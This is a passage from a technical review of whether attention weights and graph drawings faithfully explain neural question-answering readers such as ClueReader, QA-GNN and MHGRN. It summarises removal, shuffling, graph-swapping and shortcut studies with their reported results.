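Nobody in this exchange disputes that attention correlates only weakly with other measures of importance. Very different weights can also accompany the same predictions, though Wiegreffe and Pinter show that setting weights by hand for each text exaggerates how easily this happens. However, the claim that attention weights are meaningless does not hold, and neither does the inference that the original weights must be unfaithful because others would have worked. The adversarial model is a different model, and two models can reach the same answer in different ways, with each model's weights reflecting how it reached that answer.

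### Why shuffling can make so little difference

Tutek and Šnajder explain how a BiLSTM can be so insensitive to its own attention weights. In these models, the score before the final conversion to a probability is a linear function of the weighted sum, and the weights add up to 1. The score can therefore be rewritten as

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(W h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $W$ and $b$ belong to the final layer. The expression in brackets is the score the model would give if word $i$ received all the attention. Suppose three words have scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. Whatever the weights are, the result must lie between 1.9 and 2.1. If the scores were 6, 0 and 0, it could be anything from 0 to 6.

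Tutek and Šnajder found that the BiLSTM's scores resemble those in the example with 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. In a sample sentence from the film data, almost every word alone would have produced nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence. The encoder had spread information about the prediction across all the vectors before the model computed attention. On one set of news texts, the average probability of the predicted class from a single word's vector was 0.887, where 0.5 would mean that the word was neutral.

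Tutek and Šnajder then tried to stop the spreading. One of their methods penalises the model in training when a word's vector after reading differs too much from its vector before reading. On the news texts, this lowered the average probability from 0.887 to 0.615. On the film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the F1 score of the ordinary model by 13.4 points and that of the penalised model by 43.3. The penalty itself lowered the F1 score by only 1.2 points. They consider this progress towards attention that can serve as an explanation, but not a sufficient fix. Sensitivity to shuffling shows that the output depends on the weights, which a faithful heatmap requires, but it doesn't show that every word with a large weight matters.

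They also report preliminary results for deeper networks. With three recurrent layers instead of one, shuffling lowered the ordinary model's F1 score on film reviews by only 1.4 points. ClueReader's five layers are of a different kind, but they also mix the vectors repeatedly. If this mixing makes the messages from a node's neighbours similar, the weights on those messages will matter little.

Small weights can also mislead. Tutek and Šnajder, citing Pruthi and colleagues, report that researchers can train a model to assign low attention to inputs it relies on.

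### Removing items until the decision changes

Shuffling changes all the weights at once. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) instead removed one or more items at a time from the attention layer. They set the weight of each removed item to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of the vectors would shrink towards zero in a way that did not happen in training. They held attention to a lower standard than Jain and Wallace had, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain.

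Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Each dataset had five or ten classes. Some models attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, while others attended to all the words of a text together.

Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. When it didn't, the two items' weights were often close. These results give some support to attention as an explanation. But in recurrent models that attended to sentences, between 84% and 90% of documents kept the same predicted class after either removal. In another 8% to 12%, the class changed only after removing the highest-weighted sentence. Serrano and Smith suggest that the class often stayed the same because many texts repeat the relevant information. For example, any of several sentences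 may be enough to identify a question as being about sport.

To deal with repetition, they removed items cumulatively, from the largest weight downwards, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention often did better than the random order but worse than the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models that had an encoder, the gradient needed fewer removals than attention for over half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did.

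None of the rankings was very concise. For some combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the documents kept their predicted class until nearly every item had been removed, even when there were hundreds of words to remove. The few words that stand out in a heatmap of such a text don't usefully explain the decision, because the model makes the same decision without them. Even a perfectly ordered list would be too long for a person to take in.

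Much of this depended on how far the encoder spreads information. Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one in which a word's vector reflects at most two neighbours on each side, and the decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, even fewer removals were needed, and attention generally ranked the items as well as the gradient or better. As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, accuracy also fell. In the models that attended to words, accuracy on the Amazon reviews was 56.6% with a recurrent encoder and 50.2% with none.

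Serrano and Smith test only the last attention layer of text classifiers. A reader with 20 candidate answers might change its answer more easily than a classifier with five classes, and Serrano and Smith warn that a changed decision is too crude a signal when almost anything can cause one.

### A reader that combines facts and text

Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019), in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, tested attention in TextKBQA, a model closer to a graph-based reader. TextKBQA fills in the blank in sentences such as "Chicago is the third most populous city in ___". It uses facts from Freebase, a database of subjects, relations and objects, and sentences from the web that mention at least two entities. It attends to them in three rounds, each time updating its vector for the question with a weighted sum of them. Each item therefore has several attention weights,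 as in ClueReader.

The researchers compared attention with LIME and input perturbation, two methods that alter the input. Input perturbation removes one fact at a time and records the relative drop in the score of the model's answer.

For an automatic test, they mixed fake facts with the real ones. They took the facts for an unrelated question and changed the subjects to match the question at hand. One question asks who played Patrick Bateman, a serial killer on Wall Street. A sentence about ancient Judea, altered to fit, became "This year Herod divided Wall Street into four kingdoms." They checked that the model could not answer correctly from the fake facts alone, and used only questions that it still answered correctly from the mixture. An explanation method scored a hit if the fact it ranked highest was real. They used 2,661 questions:

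| Method | Share of hits |
|---|---|
| Input perturbation | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Attention, third round | 0.80 |
| Attention, average of three rounds | 0.78 |
| Attention, first round | 0.69 |
| Random choice | 0.55 |

Attention was clearly better than chance, but average attention ranked a fake fact first in more than a fifth of the questions. Attention from the third round did much better than attention from the first, though its small advantage over the average was not statistically significant.

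The test is lenient because a method scores a hit for any real fact, even one unrelated to the answer. It may also favour input perturbation, because both the test and the method depend on how the model behaves when facts are missing. That advantage alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 0.97 and 0.78, but its exact size isn't very informative.

Sydorova and colleagues then showed explanations to 25 computer science students, researchers and IT professionals. The researchers had trained a second, worse version of TextKBQA, with an F1 score of 23, compared with 40 for the better one. For questions on which both versions gave the same answer, participants saw the five top-ranked facts from each version and judged which list explained the answer better. A score above 0.5 means participants tended to prefer the better model's explanations.

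| Method | Preferred the better model | Difficult to say | Preferred the worse model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 19.5% | 31.0% | 49.5% | 0.386 |
| LIME | 23.5% | 47.5% | 29.0% | 0.476 |
| Input perturbation | 16.5% | 73.0% | 10.5% | 0.524 |

When the explanations came from attention, people preferred the worse model's more than twice as often as the better model's, so anyone using these heatmaps to decide which model to trust would tend to choose the worse one. Input perturbation ranked first, but mainly because it avoided misleading people in this way. It gave identical lists for both models in 120 of its 200 comparisons, and its advantage over LIME was not statistically significant.

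Sydorova and colleagues take it as support for their automatic test that both experiments rank the methods in the same order. The agreement is encouraging, but the human study measures plausibility, and the worse model's real reasons may sometimes look better to a person.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

Most of this evidence comes from recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Current large language models are transformers, which have many layers of attention with many heads in each. Researchers often summarise these weights by averaging them over all heads and layers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that earlier work found this average to be a fairly good predictor of which parts of a text influenced some models, but a very bad one for others.

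In one example, an American football report mentions field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards by Neil Rackers, and the question asks for his shortest. A small language model, Phi-3.5-mini, correctly answers 21. One of its attention heads puts large weights on the three distances, while two others put theirs on apparently unrelated words. The average weight over all heads is highest on a seemingly arbitrary word.

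Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. Let $A_{\ell h}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to a source $s$, such as a sentence or a document, while the model writes its answer. The score of the source is

$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient. Suppose that one head gives 0.6 to document A and 0.1 to document B, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are 0.35 and 0.45, so B looks more important. If the coefficients are 1.0 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.18.

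AT2 gets the coefficients from removal tests. For each of 2,000 training examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random subsets of the words 32 times, by preventing the model from attending to them, and recorded the probability of the original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted these probabilities as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. AT2 can then score the sources for a new answer from the model's attention weights, without removing anything.

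"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2, which scores sources by combining attention weights using learned coefficients, on Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The tests used news summaries and three sets of questions, including HotpotQA, whose questions each require information from two passages among several irrelevant ones. They measured how far the probability of the answer fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and whether the combined scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did better than average attention and gradients on both. It performed about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for each answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was poor. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

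On HotpotQA, they also used the scores to discard the less important passages and asked the model again. Its answers improved, more so with AT2 than with average attention. This is evidence that the scores are useful, but the scores could also help by finding passages relevant to the question, even if the model had not used them the first time.

AT2 can succeed where a raw heatmap fails because it learns from the effects of removal how much each head's weights have to do with the output, rather than assuming that a large weight means a large effect. A head that mostly attends to uninformative words can receive a coefficient near zero, or even a negative one. This is consistent with Jain and Wallace's results, since a combination of many sets of weights could predict the effects of removal well even when one set correlates only weakly with them.

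Calibration can't correct for a head that sends long vectors from some words and short ones from others, because AT2 gives each head a single coefficient for all texts and words. Training also rewards scores for rising and falling with the effects of removal, not for matching their size, so a score of 0.61 doesn't show how far the probability would drop. The scores are also additive. If a model needs both of two documents, the sum of their scores will overstate the effect of removing them together, because removing either one is enough to ruin the answer.

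### Recent tests with retrieved documents

Many language models now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they answer from documents that a search system has found. To study what these answers depend on, researchers mostly alter the documents or estimate the effect of altering them. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists existing methods that include gradients, models fitted to the results of removals, and faster ways to estimate leave-one-out effects.

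Asking a model which document mattered most is no substitute for removing documents and checking. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn. The model named the right one for only 26% of 200 questions. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that citations have a similar problem, because a cited document may support a claim that the model produced without using it.

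Experiments that locate the relevant parts of these models suggest that attention is only part of the mechanism. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) compared a small model's internal outputs with and without the sentence most relevant to its answer. The attention heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers, which is a reason not to weight all layers equally. The feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately and have no attention weights to display, also contributed significantly. *How Do LLMs Cite?* changed the activity inside the model and likewise attributed citing to a combination of attention heads and feed-forward layers.

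Attention can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. In the difficult cases, the average share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, too small a difference to predict whether the model would obey. The task isn't question answering, though, and averaging over heads could have hidden a difference in a few of them.

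Removal tests have their own problems with retrieved documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that these documents often overlap, which violates the assumption of independence in one common method of dividing credit among them. The order of documents can also distort the scores. Sun compared the scores of two documents when the model had answered from one of them. On two datasets with long texts, the method that ranked second overall often gave the later document the higher score even when the answer came from the earlier one. A method for explaining a reader's answers should pass this kind of test before anyone relies on its ranking of documents.

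### What carries over to graph readers

None of these experiments used ClueReader or a similar graph network. TextKBQA is the closest, since it attends repeatedly to facts about entities, but it doesn't pass messages between them. The studies of recurrent networks show that attention can be a poor explanation when an encoder has already mixed information from different words. This gives reason to suspect the same problem in ClueReader, but doesn't show that it occurs there. AT2's success doesn't validate ClueReader's drawings either, because AT2's coefficients come from removal tests on a particular language model, while Gao and colleagues don't report calibrating their line thickness against anything.

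Someone could try the same approach on ClueReader by removing random sets of nodes, recording the candidates' scores, and learning a coefficient for each head and layer, perhaps with separate coefficients for each type of edge. AT2 needed 2,000 examples. WikiHop has far more training questions than that, and MedHop has almost that many.

A transformer can attend directly to every earlier token as it writes an answer, so AT2 has attention weights that link each source to the answer. But in a graph without a catch-all edge, the memorial may have no edge to the borough's candidate node. It could then influence that node only through other nodes, and there would be no direct weight to calibrate. One would first have to combine the weights along each path, as GATT does, and then test whether coefficients for those combinations predict the effects of removal.

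Even a well-calibrated score could show only that the answer about the memorial depended on both documents. It could not show whether the model, as the drawings might suggest, used the first document to find Hampton Wick and the second to get from there to the borough. A model that treated the documents as separate hints could produce the same scores. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about the intermediate steps. Researchers have begun to look for such evidence in language models by using attribution graphs, which map how parts of a model's computation influence one another.

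## When the answer is decided outside the graph

A drawing of a reasoning graph can explain an answer only if the model computes the answer in the graph. Many neural readers can also compute it outside the graph, because their last layer receives the output of both a text encoder, which processes the wording of the question, and a graph encoder, which passes messages over a graph of facts.

### Readers with two encoders

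Researchers have studied these readers mostly on multiple-choice questions that come without documents. CommonsenseQA has 12,102 questions with five choices each, and OpenBookQA has 5,957 elementary science questions with four choices each. The facts come from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph whose nodes are about 800,000 everyday concepts and whose edges are relations such as "causes" or "is part of".

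Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, describe a reader that scores each answer choice separately. It joins the question and the choice into one text, and a pretrained language model called RoBERTa turns the text into a vector, $z^{LM}$. The reader then retrieves the concepts that the text mentions, together with those on paths of up to two steps between them, and keeps the 200 most relevant. It adds a context node, which starts with the text vector and has edges to the concepts mentioned in the text. After five layers of message passing with attention, it computes the probability of choice $a$ for question $q$:

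$$p(a \mid q) \propto \exp\big(\text{MLP}(z^{LM}, z^{GNN}, g)\big)$$

Here $z^{GNN}$ is the context node's final vector, $g$ is a summary of the other nodes, and the MLP is a small network that produces the score. The text encoder can therefore affect the answer in two ways, since its vector goes straight to the scorer and also enters the graph through the context node.

RoBERTa alone answered 68.7% of the CommonsenseQA test questions correctly, and QA-GNN answered 73.4%. Most of the accuracy was available without a graph.

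### From "crab" to "salt water"

Yasunaga and colleagues draw edges darker and thicker for higher attention weights. To find the model's reasoning, they start at the context node and use best-first search, which keeps following the most heavily weighted edge available. In one example, the search goes from the context node to "elevator" and "basement", from both to "building", and from there to "office building", the model's answer.

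In another example, Yasunaga and colleagues search from "crab" in the question and from "salt water" in the answer choice. The searches lead to "sea" and "ocean", which they interpret as concepts that bridge the reasoning between question and answer.

Such a bridge was likely to exist before the model computed any attention weights, because the retrieval step looks for concepts that link the question's concepts to the choice's. It can find linking concepts for a wrong choice too. Searching from the answer's side as well makes a connection easier to find for any choice. The weights affect which connection the search finds, but the example would be more persuasive if it were shown with the traces for the choices the model rejected.

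A thick line also means something different here than in ClueReader. In QA-GNN's printed formula, the weights on the messages a node sends add up to 1, whereas Veličković and colleagues normalise the weights on the messages a node receives. A thick line from "crab" to "sea" would mean that "sea" gets a large share of what "crab" sends, which could still be a small part of what "sea" receives. Node shading in QA-GNN's overview diagram also has a different meaning. It shows RoBERTa's estimate of how relevant a concept is to the text, which the model computes before any message passing.

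### Changing the question

Yasunaga and colleagues also examined whether attention responds to the meaning of a question. One question asks what a round brush is an example of "if it is not used for hair". QA-GNN correctly chose "art supply". In its first layer, the context node spread its attention over "hair" and "round brush", but in its last layer it put much more on "round brush". When the researchers deleted "not", attention to "hair" became strong and the model switched to "hair brush". When they kept "not" but replaced "hair" with "art", attention to "art" was weak and the model again chose "hair brush", which was correct. RoBERTa alone chose "hair brush" all three times. QA-GNN failed on a question with two negations, which asked what a reader may not become if a book is not dry.

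This is better evidence than a single drawing, because the researchers changed the question's wording and the attention changed in a sensible way. However, new wording also changes RoBERTa's vector, which influences both the attention weights and the final scorer, so the weights and the answer could change together even if the answer doesn't depend on the weights. Testing whether it does would require keeping the question fixed and altering the attention.

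A removal test in the same study provides stronger evidence. Without the edges between the context node and the concepts, accuracy on questions with negation words fell from 58.8% to 55.1%, only slightly above RoBERTa's 54.2%. Accuracy across all questions fell from 73.4% to 71.5%. Connecting the text to the graph evidently helped, but the result doesn't show that the model followed the paths in the drawings.

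### Giving questions the wrong graph

Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, tested whether the graph's facts matter by swapping graphs between questions, so that a question about crabs might come with the graph for a question about elevators. They reasoned that accuracy should fall to chance if the graph encoder does most of the reasoning, and should fall less if the text encoder does.

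The tests covered QA-GNN and MHGRN, another reader with two encoders. MHGRN builds a node's new vector from whole paths that end at the node, not only from messages sent by its direct neighbours. It uses the text vector to determine how relevant each path is, and also passes that vector to the final scorer.

On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN scored 70.26% with the right graphs and 69.72% with the wrong ones. MHGRN scored 69.71% and 69.07%. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN did slightly better with the wrong graphs. None of these differences was statistically significant.

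Aglionby and Teufel then changed the architecture in two steps to make the models rely more on the graph. First, they stopped passing the text vector to the final scorer. In QA-GNN, according to their published code, this also meant removing the context node's final vector, which left only the summary of the other nodes. Second, they froze the text encoder as well, so that training could not adapt it to the task. Without such training, RoBERTa's vectors gave accuracy only just above chance.

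The table shows the average accuracy over ten training runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, right graphs | CommonsenseQA, wrong graphs | OpenBookQA, right graphs | OpenBookQA, wrong graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, original | 70.26 (1.02) | 69.72 (0.53) | 62.98 (3.03) | 65.24 (2.90) |
| QA-GNN, no text vector in scorer | 64.68 (1.42) | 60.68 (2.26) | 52.36 (10.12) | 53.66 (6.75) |
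| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 30.46 (1.19) | 19.50 (1.32) | 40.70 (2.36) | 25.26 (2.28) |
| MHGRN, original | 69.71 (0.73) | 69.07 (0.91) | 65.98 (2.48) | 65.50 (1.68) |
| MHGRN, no text vector in scorer | 24.66 (0.79) | 19.64 (1.12) | 42.56 (6.60) | 31.96 (13.18) |
| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 24.45 (0.68) | 19.76 (1.31) | 41.04 (2.37) | 36.00 (10.11) |

Aglionby and Teufel give chance as 25% for both datasets. That is right for OpenBookQA, but CommonsenseQA has five choices, so guessing should score 20%. MHGRN scored 24.66% on CommonsenseQA with the right graphs. This looks like guessing if chance is 25%, and Aglionby and Teufel suspect that the graphs contained no useful information for the task. But the score is higher than 20% and than the 19.64% it scored with the wrong graphs, which suggests that the right graphs provided a little useful information.

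QA-GNN scored 60.68% on CommonsenseQA with the wrong graphs, three times the rate expected from guessing, even though its scorer received only a summary of the nodes. The information must have come from the text encoder, either through messages from the context node or through the text vector's role in weighting the nodes for the summary. A drawing of the model's attention weights would show thick and thin lines between irrelevant concepts, often alongside a correct answer. Message passing can evidently carry an answer unrelated to the nodes' labels.

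MHGRN gives the text encoder less opportunity to do this, because the text vector affects the graph only by weighting paths. On CommonsenseQA, removing the text vector from MHGRN's scorer was enough to reduce accuracy with the wrong graphs to chance. On OpenBookQA, the results with the wrong graphs varied so much between runs that the averages are hard to interpret.

Both changes made the answers depend more on the graph but greatly reduced accuracy. With the right graphs, QA-GNN's accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and 22 on OpenBookQA, and MHGRN's fell by 45 and 25. Aglionby and Teufel argue that faithful explanations are valuable enough to justify further work on such designs, but leave open how to keep the accuracy reasonable.

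They also warn that swapping graphs is only a proxy for faithfulness, so some of their conclusions may be too strong or too weak. A large drop would show that the answer depends on the graph, but not that it depends on the edges a particular explanation highlights. They recommend choosing those edges with methods designed to be faithful, such as GraphMask, rather than with attention.

Another limitation is that Aglionby and Teufel's code both trains and tests the models on the swapped graphs. A model that has never had a useful graph can learn to ignore graphs. The 69.72% accuracy of the model trained on swapped graphs shows that a good graph isn't necessary to score that well, but the model trained on the right graphs may still have used them, perhaps on questions where the text alone would have been enough. Swapping the graphs only after training would test directly whether it did.

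It is also unclear how much the graph helps. Yasunaga and colleagues reported a gain of 4.7 percentage points over RoBERTa alone, but the QA-GNN that Aglionby and Teufel retrained scored about three points lower than the published model. If the retrained model benefited less from the right graphs, the swap would have lowered its accuracy less.

### Agreement with and without the text

Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, approached the problem from the other side. They took a trained model, cut off the text encoder's contribution without retraining, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. For $N$ questions, their measure of fidelity is

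$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_i^{\setminus z}\big]$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the full model's answer to question $i$, $\hat{y}_i^{\setminus z}$ is its answer without the text encoder's contribution, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the answers match on 40 out of 100 questions, fidelity is 40%.

To raise this figure, they add a penalty to the training objective:

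$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\, J\big(P, P^{\setminus z}\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and $J$ is a version of Jensen-Shannon divergence that measures the difference between the model's probabilities with and without the text encoder. The number $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. They applied this training to QA-GNN, MHGRN and GreaseLM, a reader that mixes the two encoders more closely. The test results before and after were as follows:

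| Model and dataset | Fidelity before | Fidelity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 39.8% | 98.7% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| GreaseLM, CommonsenseQA | 40.7% | 98.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 51.0% | 95.0% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 45.5% | 98.0% | 70.4% | 80.0% |
| GreaseLM, OpenBookQA | 62.7% | 99.6% | 71.6% | 82.4% |
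| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 73.0% | 97.4% | 67.4% | 66.6% |

Zhai and Zubiaga's text gives QA-GNN's starting fidelity on CommonsenseQA as 75.7%, but the increase they report is consistent with the starting value of 39.8% in their table. They also compare these figures with figures for models whose text encoder was frozen. The frozen-encoder figures closely match accuracies that Aglionby and Teufel reported, so they probably don't measure fidelity.

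The low figures before the new training mean that in most cases the graph part could not reproduce the full model's answers by itself, so a drawing of the graph left out something that mattered. High agreement is harder to interpret, because models can agree simply by being right. Two unrelated models that each answer 75% of five-choice questions correctly would agree on about 58% of them if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong choices.

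Fidelity above 95% is far higher than that, but the training rewarded matching outputs, which can have different causes. For the question about crabs, the text encoder might favour "salt water" because the words often occur together, while the graph encoder favours it because its graph has many edges. The answers would match, but a path through "sea" would not describe how either encoder reached its answer. Zhai and Zubiaga themselves warn that the same outcome does not guarantee the same cause.

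Text may also still have reached the graph part. Zhai and Zubiaga kept the node features when they cut off the text encoder, and in describing the training they write that these features come from running the question and answer choice through RoBERTa. The node features could then still have encoded the text encoder's answer. This would help explain why QA-GNN's accuracy on OpenBookQA stayed close to 80% without the text encoder's contribution, while Aglionby and Teufel's version with a frozen encoder reached only 40.70%.

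Their other experiment is more relevant to drawings. They masked nodes in the final graph layer, starting with those with the highest attention weights, and measured accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Masking a tenth of the nodes left QA-GNN's accuracy nearly unchanged with ordinary training but lowered it by around 10% with the new training. In the models with the new training, masking by attention also lowered accuracy more than masking at random, so attention gave some indication of which nodes mattered in those models. The test did not check whether the model combined the nodes along a path.

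### Counting edges

Even when the graph affects the answer, it may do so in a much simpler way than a drawing suggests. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pruned QA-GNN with a method that removes as many of a network's parameters as it can during training. Accuracy did not fall. The pruning removed most of the parameters in the layers that compute attention weights, but kept more in the layer that computes message content. It could entirely discard the vectors that represent the concepts. It mostly kept the part that processes the types of edges and nodes.

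They then built a model that uses only counts from the graph. For each answer choice, it counts how often each relation links each pair of node types, such as how often "is" links an answer concept to a question concept. A small network turns the counts into a graph score, which the model adds to RoBERTa's score for the text. The model scored 73.62% on CommonsenseQA, or 74.13% when the counts also covered two-step connections, compared with 73.41% for QA-GNN.

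A counter of this kind has no access to the names of the concepts in the graph. Replacing "sea" with "desert" while keeping the edge and node types the same would not change its graph score. The link from "crab" through "sea" to "salt water" could raise the score, but only through the number and types of its edges.

The result shows that the accuracy of these graph-based readers is no evidence of complex reasoning over concepts, but it doesn't prove that QA-GNN itself counts edges. Wang and colleagues found that the questions their model got right overlapped more with those of other graph-based readers than with RoBERTa's. But separate training runs of their model also differed noticeably, which makes small differences in overlap hard to interpret.

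Adding the two scores at least makes it possible to see where an answer was decided. Here are some invented scores for two choices:

| Choice | Text score | Graph score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Fresh water | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The model answers "salt water" although the graph gives more support to "fresh water". A drawing of the graph for "salt water" could still show a clear path from "crab", and a viewer would attribute the answer to that path when the text encoder determined it. QA-GNN's score is harder to split between its inputs because the scorer combines them in a nonlinear network.

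Wang and colleagues also built a version that learns a "soft count" between 0 and 1 for each type of edge and adds these counts up as messages pass through the graph. It scored 74.48% with less than 1% of the trainable parameters of earlier graph encoders. They consider it highly interpretable because an edge with a higher count contributes more to the graph score. But the nine edge types with the highest counts all link question concepts to each other. These concepts are normally the same for every answer choice, so the edges would look important in a drawing but add about the same amount to each choice's score, which wouldn't help decide between the choices.

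These results are hard to reconcile with those from swapping the graphs. If counting edges adds about five percentage points to RoBERTa's 68.69%, using the wrong graphs should have lowered QA-GNN's score by more than half a point. The studies trained their models differently, and Wang and colleagues took the competing models' scores from Yasunaga and colleagues instead of retraining those models. It is therefore still unclear how much the graph contributes on CommonsenseQA.

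### Whether multi-hop questions need a graph

A reader that answers from documents might need its graph more than one that answers commonsense questions, which come without documents. Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested such a reader on HotpotQA in *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?* Its graph connects two entities if they have the same name or appear in the same sentence. They compared it with a version without the graph, which sent the text encoder's output straight to the prediction layer. They scored both versions by joint F1, which combines the accuracy of the answer with that of the sentences chosen as evidence.

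The graph made almost no difference when the text encoder, a large version of RoBERTa, was trained along with the rest of the model: joint F1 was 73.93 with the graph and 73.78 without it. When the encoder was frozen, the scores were 63.75 with the graph and 59.76 without it. The graph was therefore useful only when the text encoder couldn't adapt to the task.

Even the gain of four points may not have come from the edges. With the text encoder frozen, Shao and colleagues compared attention restricted to the graph's edges with attention between all entities. Joint F1 was 61.91 with the restriction and 61.77 without it. Two ordinary transformer layers, which attend to all the words and use no entity graph, scored 63.82. The model seems to have benefited from extra layers for combining information, whether or not those layers followed the graph's edges.

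They also found that some of RoBERTa's own attention heads link entities to each other, including across sentences. A text encoder may therefore combine facts before the graph encoder receives anything. In that case, the model could reason in several steps, but the drawing would show the wrong part of the model.

### Questions with a shortcut

Sometimes the model doesn't need a chain. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) describes a HotpotQA question that asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended chain goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and from there to Delhi. But one sentence calls the Oberoi Group "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which resembles the question so closely that a model can find the answer without connecting the family to the group.

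Chen and Durrett measured how common this is with two models that score each sentence separately and so cannot combine facts from different sentences. The better model picked a sentence containing the answer for 66.1% of WikiHop questions and 57.2% of HotpotQA questions. Choosing sentences at random did so for about 6% of questions in each dataset. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures may overstate how many questions have a real shortcut.

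In their other test, they trained a model on WikiHop's questions and candidates without any documents. It answered 59.7% of the development questions correctly, compared with 64.8% for Entity-GCN, an earlier graph-based reader. Part of this accuracy may come from ruling out candidates of the wrong type. In one example, the question asks for a person's employer, and only one candidate, a university, is an organisation that could employ someone.

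People can also answer many multi-hop questions without all the supposedly necessary evidence. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) reports that people answered over 80% of HotpotQA questions even when some of the paragraphs the questions were supposed to require were withheld. A model limited to single-hop reasoning reached an F1 of 67, comparable to the best multi-hop models of the time. Min and colleagues point to questions that ask for a specific type of entity and to repeated facts as sources of these shortcuts.

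When the data contain a shortcut, a given model may or may not use it, so neither a correct answer nor a chain in the documents is evidence that the model followed the chain. Even if a graph-based reader used the shortcut, the rules that build the graph would still add the chain's edges, and those edges would still receive attention weights.

### ClueReader's own way around the graph

*ClueReader* has no separate text route to its final score, so it lacks the shortcut that Aglionby and Teufel removed from QA-GNN. This is an advantage, and it means the results for the original QA-GNN and MHGRN don't transfer directly to *ClueReader*.

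But the QA-GNN that scored 60.68% with the wrong graphs had no direct route either. ClueReader's text encoder and gates both put the question into the nodes' vectors, so each candidate node can combine the candidate's name with the question, even if it receives nothing useful from its neighbours. Chen and Durrett's model without documents used the same two inputs and answered 59.7% of WikiHop's development questions correctly. ClueReader got 66.5% right, or about 350 more of the 5,129 questions. It may well have used the documents for more than those 350, but we can't tell from its accuracy alone.

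Shao and colleagues' main result is weaker evidence about ClueReader, because the graph became unnecessary only when they fine-tuned a large pretrained language model. ClueReader starts from GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors learned from a large body of text, and encodes them with a BiLSTM, so it may depend more on its graph. Shao and colleagues' comparison of attention with and without hand-written edges is more relevant, because the catch-all edge in the 2021 account also lets every node attend to every other. The rule-based edges would therefore differ from the rest only because the model treats each edge type separately.

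The original swapped-graph experiment would not work on ClueReader, because the candidate answers are nodes and would be swapped too. A suitable version would keep each question's nodes and their starting vectors but connect the nodes at random. Retraining the model on these graphs would test whether its accuracy depends on having the right edges. Rewiring the graphs given to the already trained model and counting how many answers change would come closer to testing the published drawings, although the unfamiliar graphs might disrupt the model for other reasons.

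## Removing evidence to see what the answer depends on

The drawings in *ClueReader* are supposed to show a chain from a subject node through reasoning nodes to a mention and its candidate. The paper's removal tests, which isolate whole types of node, fit poorly with that chain.

### What ClueReader lost without each type of node

Gao and colleagues isolated a type of node by removing the edges that connect it to the rest of the graph. They also tested the model with no message passing. The WikiHop figures exclude development questions whose answers an annotator had marked as not following from the documents.

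| What they removed | WikiHop accuracy | Change in points | MedHop accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.45% | | 48.25% | |
| Subject nodes | 70.95% | −0.50 | 47.37% | −0.88 |
| Reasoning nodes | 70.77% | −0.68 | 47.37% | −0.88 |
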